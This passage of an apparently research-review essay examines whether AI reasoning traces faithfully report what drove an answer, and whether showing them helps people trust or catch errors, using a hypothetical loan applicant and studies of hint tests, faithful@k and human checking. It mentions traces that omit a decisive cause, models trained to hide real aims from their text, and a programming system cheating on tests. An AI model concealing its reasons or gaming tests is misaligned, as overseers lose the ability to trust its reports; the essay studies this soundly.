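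They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, the hint test flagged at least 80% of the traces from swayed cases in every setting. They then applied two other measures to the flagged traces. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the flagged traces passed, and in one small model as many as 60% did. The other measure trains the model to forget a single reasoning step, and the whole trace passes if forgetting any one step changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the flagged traces they could test passed in every setting.

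These results are good evidence that many flagged traces affect the answer. However, both measures test whether the text affects the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text mentions a particular cause. A trace about Ana's debts could pass both measures and still omit her postcode.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. They gave a model the question without the hint, along with a trace it had written when the hint was present, and compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability under the original trace. With the professor hint, the altered trace measurably changed that probability for every small model and task, although none of these traces mentioned the hint. The hint had evidently changed the reasoning, so the trace did more than justify an answer that was already fixed.

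This is a point in favour of traces, but it doesn't help Ana much. Her postcode could bias the model's discussion of her debts, so that it labels figures "too high" that it would accept from someone else. The trace would then have helped cause the refusal, but it would still give her no reason to ask about the postcode.

Their best-known argument concerns repeated attempts. If a trace omits the hint only because it is a compressed account, then other attempts at the same question should sometimes include it. They define faithful@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint, counting only attempts that end in the hinted answer. If a question has n such attempts and c of them mention the hint, then

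faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts omit the hint, and the published figures average the result over many questions. For example, if one of four attempts mentions the hint and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs omit it, so faithful@2 is 0.5.

The researchers generated 128 attempts per question. With the professor hint, the small model Gemma-3-4b-it scored nearly 0.9 for mentioning the hint at 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The Gemma result is the source of the claim that larger budgets, meaning more attempts, raise mention of the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three, though a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved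 with every type of hint. The paper's abstract attributes much apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but this experiment did not test whether longer traces would mention the hint more often.

An example with invented numbers shows what the measure means for Ana. Suppose each run of her application has a 0.25 probability of mentioning her postcode, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight runs mentions it is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 0.90. But the lender sends Ana the trace from only one run, which still has a 0.25 chance of mentioning it.

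Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@k merely picks out lucky runs. They reply that luck should produce similar growth for every type of hint, apart from differences in the starting rate. But those differences alone could explain the pattern. If each attempt mentions a hint with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is about 0.89. If the probability is 0.001, the chance is under 0.02. Luck would therefore produce a steep curve for the first hint and a flat one for the second.

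Their automated judge was also poor at recognising mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the two other measures on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held, but the faithful@k figures still depend on the judge.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but respond that any notable degree of it is dangerous. Their completeness condition supports a stronger reply, because a hint that changed the answer is a critical cause, which a complete explanation would include. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace without the hint may contain nothing false, but it doesn't explain to the reader why the model gave that answer.

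One objection is that people rationalise too, and nobody checks a loan officer's stated reasons against the officer's brain activity. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields people's reasons can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents, but many users of traces don't check them this way. They add that training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways nobody may inspect a person's mind. The first reply is the most convincing for lending, although it is an argument for checking the trace rather than discarding it.

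Some traces do seem to report the computation well. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied multi-step arithmetic problems. The models had not worked out the answer when they finished reading the question, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote. The researchers conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the computation. This doesn't settle whether a lender should trust its model's traces, because a model might be able to weigh a few fields on a loan form without writing anything down.

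### Flagging trouble and explaining a decision

People who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour can accept incomplete traces, because one incriminating sentence may be enough to show, for example, that a programming system is cheating on its tests. Barez and colleagues support this use of traces, though they deny that a trace alone is an explanation.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that establishing faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. They use "monitorability" to mean that a particular monitor, whether a person or a model, detects a particular behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline.

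*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also tests monitorability and faithfulness separately. To measure monitorability, the researchers alter an input so that the answer changes, then check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the trace alone. To measure faithfulness, they have another model read an answer and its trace and predict the answer to a slightly different input. The score reflects how much the trace improves the prediction. In Ana's case, the faithfulness test would show whether someone who had read her trace could predict the outcome if her postcode were different.

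Traces, faithful or not, don't automatically alert readers to mistakes either. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses by other models. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, its grades were right 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it accepted a technically impossible explanation of a memory error. Two human reviewers rejected that explanation.

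In a second experiment, on a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the researchers added a hint from an authority. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the traces may have contributed nothing. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, and the results don't show whether the traces were faithful.

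The two uses differ most clearly when a lender makes many decisions. Suppose, again as an invented example, that postcode is the deciding factor in 1,000 refusals and each trace independently mentions it with probability 0.25. An auditor who read 20 of these traces would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one mention, and could then start an investigation. But about 750 of the applicants would receive a trace that left the postcode out, and Ana could not tell from hers whether she was one of them.

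## Does seeing the reasoning make people trust the system more?

The employee who confirms Ana's refusal is no better placed than she is to notice a missing postcode. Both might still trust the system more than if the screen had said only "refused". Most experiments find that people who see reasoning trust the system more than people who don't, though the effect is usually small and some experiments find none. Some researchers ask people how much they trust the system, while others measure reliance by counting how often people go along with it.

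### The same model with and without a summary

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States a chatbot and ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time, but did not tell participants.

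One group saw only GPT-5's answers. Another also saw a summary of the reasoning behind each answer. A third saw the full raw trace of a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to reveal its answer.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
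| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |

Only the first two groups are directly comparable, because they used the same model and neither had to press a button. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. It raised enjoyment (how interesting and exciting people found the system) by about 0.45 standard deviations. But the summary did not make the model more accurate, and it made no significant difference to how many problems people solved (an effect of −0.05 standard deviations).

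Even this comparison is imperfect, because the summary group also had to rate the reasoning after every problem, which may have made them think harder about it than they would at work. They took 59 minutes on average, against 43 for the answer-only group.

The full-trace group solved fewer problems than the answer-only group, by about half a standard deviation (0.54). The long trace may not be the cause, because gpt-oss-20b may write less clearly than GPT-5 or make different mistakes, even though both got five problems right. The button gave people a chance to work out their own answer first, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped. But it also let people move on without seeing the model's answer, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

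Contrary to the study's predictions, reasoning did not improve scores, and summaries did not help people judge their own performance. The answer-only group overestimated its score by 1.74 problems, the summary group by 1.96 and the full-trace group by 2.44. Only the gap between the full-trace and answer-only groups was statistically significant. The choice of display accounted for 1.8% of the variation in trust, 4.6% in enjoyment, 5.2% in problems solved and 2.1% in overestimation.

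In the full-trace group, 35% of people said they mostly took the AI's answers, and 21% said they formed their own answer first and then compared. The summary group was more evenly split, at 27.5% and 29%. But people's accounts of their own care may not be reliable. Across all three groups, those who reported more planning and checking of their thinking tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). A lender should therefore be cautious when its employees say they check the model's reasoning.

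### Overriding a system that lacks a fact

Extra trust matters more if it stops people from using information the system doesn't have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, a preregistered experiment with 752 people acting as hiring managers. (This is not the Chen group at Anthropic that ran hint tests.) Each participant judged 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

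For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two scores, one for education and one for experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. It was the most useful of the three because it had a weight of 1.5 in the formula that generated the right decisions, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

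Some participants saw only the recommendation, after a spinner labelled "AI is thinking". Others saw either a brief text with one argument or an extensive text with three. The spinner lasted as long as the brief text took to appear, so waiting time alone cannot explain a difference between the spinner group and the brief-text group.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
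| Agreement with the AI, participants also know personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The researchers use "trust" to mean agreement with the AI, which is closer to reliance. Showing the reasoning raised agreement by one or two percentage points when participants and the AI had the same information, though for the brief text the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It raised agreement by about four points when participants knew something the AI didn't and so had more reason to disagree. Over 20 candidates, four points is less than one extra agreement per person.

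Participants relied less on their knowledge of personality fit, but they clearly still used it, since it made every group much more accurate. The 3.2-point gap between the no-reasoning and extensive groups amounts to about two-thirds of a correct decision in 20, and even this may overstate the harm. The researchers report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy for the first 20 candidates, when agreeing with the AI was a good policy, and a group that starts out more accurate has less room to improve.

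The text in this experiment was also probably more one-sided than a raw trace. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning as three reasons for its decision, in the first person, as if the writer were still working it out. Participants were in effect reading an argument for a decision already made. A raw trace might include doubts that would have made them more cautious. Still, a lender could easily display a text like this one.

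Suppose a loan officer knows that Ana has just started a better-paid job, which the application form doesn't show. The officer is in much the same position as these participants. Officers review refusals partly to catch facts like this, so if the displayed reason, "debt too high for income", makes the officer a little less likely to object, it has weakened a check meant to protect Ana.

### Correct reasoning and confident wording

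People also respond to what the reasoning contains. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues had 68 people ask a language model six factual questions and read its answers and explanations. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was "no" in both versions, but the flawed explanation placed Miami in California.

The researchers also varied how certain the model sounded. Some explanations ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an admission of hesitation, and some with neither. Finally, they varied when the explanation appeared, showing it with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant clicked a button.

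Participants' average trust in the information, on a five-point scale, was 4.09 with correct explanations and 3.81 with flawed ones. It was 4.14 when the model sounded certain, 3.97 when it didn't mention certainty and 3.75 when it sounded hesitant. Participants also accepted more answers when the explanations were correct (94%, compared with 86% when they were flawed) and when the model sounded certain (96%, compared with 84% when it sounded hesitant).

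Many users said they read the explanations to check the model's logic, and the effect of correctness on their ratings suggests that at least some of them did. But the sentence about certainty shifted trust at least as much, even though the experimenters had assigned it regardless of the explanation's quality. A company could therefore make its system seem more trustworthy by adding one sentence to each explanation.

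How the explanation was displayed had no significant effect on trust, which averaged 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03 across the three formats. This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, since only about 23 people saw each one and the study could easily have missed a small difference. The study also can't show whether displaying an explanation raises trust, because every format offered one. Sun and colleagues write that flawed explanations lowered trust more than showing none, but their experiment had no condition without an explanation.

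### Ease of reading

One proposed explanation is that people mistake ease of reading for understanding. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reviews evidence that readers use it to judge whether something is true. A well-written reasoning trace is easy to follow, so readers may feel they understand the problem, or that the answer must be right.

Fernandes and colleagues favour this account. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Seeing the reasoning raised both trust and enjoyment, but when the analysis included both, only enjoyment predicted how far people overestimated their scores. They take this as a sign of fluency, because it suggests that people took a pleasant exchange as evidence that they had done well.

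The data support this only indirectly, because enjoyment is different from ease of reading. The same questionnaire included a closer measure, covering clarity and ease of use, on which the summary group scored 0.94 and the answer-only group 0.89, with no significant difference. The summary thus raised trust without making the system seem noticeably clearer or easier to use. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing all ten problems, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the system more for that reason. And in the cleanest comparison, the summary did not significantly increase overestimation, so there is little for enjoyment to explain.

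*Beyond "Made with AI"* offers some further support for the idea that fluency misleads readers. Its 81 participants did not reliably rate true text above fluent falsehoods (the averages were 5.78 for true text and 6.28 for falsehoods), but they might also have lacked the knowledge to tell the two apart. A direct test would change how smoothly a trace reads while keeping its content and length the same. Fernandes and colleagues propose a similar test for future work.

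### Length and effort

Readers might also take a long trace as a sign that the system has worked hard. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that length matters. In one set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

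People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a statement of certainty. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none. For short explanations versus none, it was over 100. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

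These results show that longer explanations can raise confidence, but not that people were judging effort. Longer explanations usually contain more reasons and detail, which people may have found convincing in themselves. The models were also older (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and they wrote the explanations after choosing their answers.

Other experiments found no benefit from additional length. In the hiring experiment, three arguments produced no more agreement than one. The LSAT participants showed almost the same trust whether they saw full traces or summaries, although that comparison is less useful because the models differed.

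*Worth the Wait?* (2026) examines the labor illusion, people's tendency to value a service more when they can see the work behind it. It found that chatbot answers did worse with users when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually. But slowing the gradual display further brought no detectable gain. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points in users' votes. An earlier experiment by Buell and Norton likewise found that displaying the work mattered but the amount of work did not.

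Together, these studies suggest that showing some reasoning makes a system more appealing, but that showing more adds little. Steyvers and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, because they found stronger evidence of a difference between no reasons and a few than between a few and many. But they measured the strength of that evidence with Bayes factors, and a larger Bayes factor doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect.

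### A reason without content

If having some reason matters more than having a long one, perhaps an empty reason would work too. This idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big otherwise.

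| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to requests that come with a reason, until they have enough at stake to pay attention.

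Popular accounts often leave out the big favours and claim that any "because" will work. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the data are also too limited to support that claim. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The small-favour result is based on about 15 people in each group. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the experiment with different reasons and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason.

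In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations make people trust software more. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

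The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people did in each of the other groups. With groups this small, a split as uneven as zero against four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One was that people would get the best result from the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is a poor argument, but it offers a reason to expect a better result, and the participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

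A larger experiment gives the idea only partial support. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim American Social Security benefits. An empty explanation might be that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while a useful one would be that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. People were equally satisfied with the AI whichever kind they got, but those given useful explanations did better on a later test than those given empty ones. All groups also rated their satisfaction with the practice session, and it was no higher with empty explanations than with none.

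Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when people thought they came from a machine. If that holds more widely, first-person reasoning might increase trust by sounding like a person, though Liu did not test reasoning traces.

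In some experiments, explanations did not increase trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect. Its participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and at 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Their reported reliance on the AI did not differ significantly either.

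There is better evidence that adding a reason of some kind tends to raise trust than that an empty reason works as well as a real one. The LSAT and hiring experiments both support the first claim, as does *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), in which trust rose whether the explanation used rules, pictures or ordinary language. The second claim rests mostly on small studies, and the flawed explanations about Miami lowered trust.

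Langer and colleagues' distinction between small and big favours may still matter for Ana's loan. She has a lot at stake and would probably read a one-line reason closely. An employee confirming the fortieth refusal of the day has much less at stake and might accept almost anything that looked like a reason. The copier data are too noisy to establish this, and the newer experiments recruited mostly online volunteers rather than loan officers or rejected applicants.

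## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

More trust in a system helps people when its answers are right and harms them when its answers are wrong. The small rise in trust that Fernandes and colleagues measured when people saw a reasoning summary therefore doesn't show by itself that the summary helped. The same is true of greater reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the predictions alone. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the extra predictions they followed were correct.

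Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people rely on the AI where it is right and on themselves where it is wrong, a definition that *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) takes from earlier work. Measuring it requires both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. A display that only persuades people raises both rates, while one that informs them widens the gap between the two. Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% on both rates and someone who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both, because neither is distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

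For the employee who reviews refusals at Ana's lender, the first rate is the share of sound refusals the employee confirms, and the second is the share of unsound refusals they confirm. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, but oversight does little for Ana unless the employee confirms few unsound refusals.

### Eight exam problems, half of them answered wrongly

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment on displayed reasoning from which both rates can be calculated. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the subjects, but mostly not well enough to solve the problems. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, earning 25 cents per correct judgement on top of a fixed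 payment.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only R1's answer. The second also saw the raw trace, and the third saw the answer with a summary of the trace instead. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, generated by another model, with reasons to believe the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might or might not be correct.

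The paper reports precision and recall for each group. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Since everyone saw as many right answers as wrong ones, these two figures also give the second rate:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

When people saw the raw trace, recall was 76.0%, so they would accept 76 of every 100 right answers. Precision was 57.9%, meaning that 57.9% of the answers they accepted were right. If there were also 100 wrong answers, people would accept about 131 answers in total, including about 55 wrong ones.

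| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

(The paper also prints the two rates directly in another table, where they differ from these by up to a point and a half.)

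Palod and colleagues put more weight on what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If a system were right 95% of the time, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have a false trust of only 5%. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers avoid this problem because they are calculated separately.

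### Did the trace inform people or only persuade them?

The raw trace raised the share of correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%, exactly as much as the two-sided explanation did. It led people to accept 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. A text that persuaded people regardless of correctness should have raised the two rates by similar amounts. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

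The summary group accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, so the two-sided explanation wasn't the only display that improved both rates. The verdict comes closest to fitting the one-sided explanation, which increased acceptance of wrong answers the most (by 5 points) but also increased acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

These results lean towards the trace being informative, but they don't prove it, and a larger experiment could easily reverse them. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, every rate in the table rests on about 100 judgements. By a standard calculation, the trace's true effect on wrong answers could be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 14. A rise of 14 points would nearly match the increase for right answers, and it would then be fair to say that the trace merely persuades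 people.

The evidence for the two-sided explanation is also weaker than it looks. People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017), but the differences from the raw trace (p = 0.14) and from the answer alone (p = 0.16) were not significant. One analysis found that people judged more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but a simpler comparison put the advantage between −2.6 and 17.0 points, a range that includes zero. The trace group was equally accurate, so any support these results give to two-sided explanations applies about as well to traces.

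*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of AI advice. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding from the overall improvement that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. For someone in Ana's position, the main point is that neither experiment showed that reasoning made people better at rejecting wrong answers.

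After each problem, Palod and colleagues also asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the raw traces, although of the two, only the trace was written while R1 was working out its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. People apparently treated a confusing trace as a warning sign, and it was a fairly good one. An unhelpful summary was a poorer warning, with 58% of judgements correct. Tidying up a trace may therefore remove some of the signs of trouble, although these subgroups are small.

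Which display is better also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 refusals are sound and 100 are not, and the rates from the exam problems carried over. Replacing a two-sided explanation with a raw trace would lead employees to confirm about 72 more of the sound refusals, saving time, and about 8 more of the unsound ones. A lender might be content with that exchange, but the 8 applicants would not. (In practice the rates would probably change, since people who know that a system is usually right are likely to accept more of its answers.)

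### Arguments for and against

Other researchers have tested whether two-sided arguments help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. The participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right (its accuracy was 75%). Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. These arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Presumably they also led some people to doubt correct answers.

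*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported better results. People chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life, before and after reading a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one claim and people could question it, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19.

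In both studies, the experimenters assigned the single adviser its position, so it defended the wrong claim about half the time. An ordinary model usually gives reasons for its own answer, which is right more than half the time. The comparison therefore exaggerates the danger of reading one-sided reasoning from a good system. Its estimate may be about right for the cases that matter most here, in which the system has made a mistake and displays an argument for it.

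A two-sided explanation also has a weakness, because the model has to find objections even when the answer is right. For one correct answer in Palod and colleagues' experiment, the objections were mostly a list of mistakes someone might make with an integral. A reader who doesn't know how to do the integral can't tell that these are filler.

The two-sided explanation is also not meant to report how R1 reached its answer, since another model wrote it afterwards. A text can therefore help people catch wrong answers without being at all faithful to the reasoning behind them. If Ana's lender displayed a two-sided explanation, the case against refusing her might include the fact that her income figure is a year old, and the employee might then check it. But there would be no particular reason for the objections to include her postcode, since nothing in her application shows that it made a difference.

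### Mistakes that readers miss

How well readers catch a mistake depends a lot on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written moral judgement about a situation shown in a picture and a short text, with step-by-step reasoning leading up to the judgement. The researchers either left the reasoning intact or planted one flaw by removing an important step, contradicting an earlier one, or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

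The table gives the share of people who said it did. The last two columns separate judgements that matched the dataset's label ("acceptable" or "unacceptable") from those that didn't.

| Reasoning | All judgements | Judgement matched the label | Judgement did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

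Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and fabrications planted in the reasoning, but only 39% of the omissions. Even the 39% overstates how well they detected omissions. Because 15.5% of people reported an error in reasoning that had none, removing an important step raised the share reporting an error by only 24 percentage points. Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models wrote without any planted errors.

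Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed more with the system's judgement tended to trust it much more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). The second correlation may partly reflect people agreeing less because they had noticed an error, and the researchers don't claim that agreement causes inattention.

The last two columns suggest that people who saw an acceptable verdict were less willing to report errors, but no worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. People reported more errors when the judgement didn't match the label, even when the reasoning was intact. The difference in reported errors between reasoning with a missing step and intact reasoning was 27 points when the judgement matched and 21 when it didn't. The effect would be much the same in a lender's office, since an employee who finds a refusal reasonable is less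 likely to raise a doubt about it.

Confident wording reduced error reports too. People reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", 47.0% when its tone was neutral and 50.4% when it was hesitant. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

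Ana's missing postcode is an omission, and probably a harder one to notice than those in the experiment. Removing a step, as Park and colleagues did, left a gap in the argument, but "Debt too high for income" is a complete reason for a refusal. The participants also had to answer a direct question about errors, which an employee working through a pile of refusals does not. The 39% therefore probably overstates how often people would notice an omission like Ana's.

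Using another AI model to look for omissions is an imperfect remedy. Six models caught between 30% and 68% of them. In a separate test, an instruction aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then reported errors in half of the examples with nothing omitted.

### Does a better layout help?

A clearer layout might make a mistake easier to find if it appears in the text. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers asked 125 American undergraduates to check ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read ordinary paragraphs. The others could use interactive controls to work through the same reasoning, shown as highlighted steps, simple code or a diagram.

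| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called all of them wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, which is better than any of the groups. A higher score might therefore mean closer reading or just more suspicion. The second column is more convincing, since suspicion alone won't tell anyone which step is faulty. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, for finding the step and for response time, apparently by mistake, but its separate comparisons support the first two results.)

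The students could also check each step by doing the arithmetic themselves. They all saw reasoning in some form, so the experiment compares layouts and can't show whether seeing reasoning is better than seeing none.

Plain text did much better in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). The researchers tested six formats for GPT-5's reasoning on 50 people recruited in university classes. The formats included an answer-first response, ordinary step-by-step text, a plan followed by its solution, and a series of smaller problems. All the original answers were correct, and the researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning.

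Step-by-step text had the lowest false-alarm rate (7.7%), and people located the planted error 95.5% of the time. The plan format was the most popular, but it had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, and people located only 57.1% of its errors. The series of smaller problems had the highest false-alarm rate (20.8%), but people located 90.5% of its errors.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that help them less, but the evidence is weak. Each person checked each format once, so false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably mean 2 in 26 and 5 in 24. Only two more people preferred the plan than the step-by-step text (13 against 11). The difference in how well people located errors is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. But each person saw the same problem in all six formats, which gave them unusual practice at it.

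The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was presented, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, which also changed the content. A short series of steps may be easy to check, and highlighting may make it easier still, but a plan or a template adds more text for the reader to check.

### Something to check the reasoning against

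Evidence from data analysis is also fairly encouraging. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) had 84 people analyse data with a prototype AI assistant. Displaying its reasoning significantly improved what they call representational fidelity, roughly how accurate a picture of the data people got from the system. The results also suggested that displaying the reasoning indirectly helped people do the task better.

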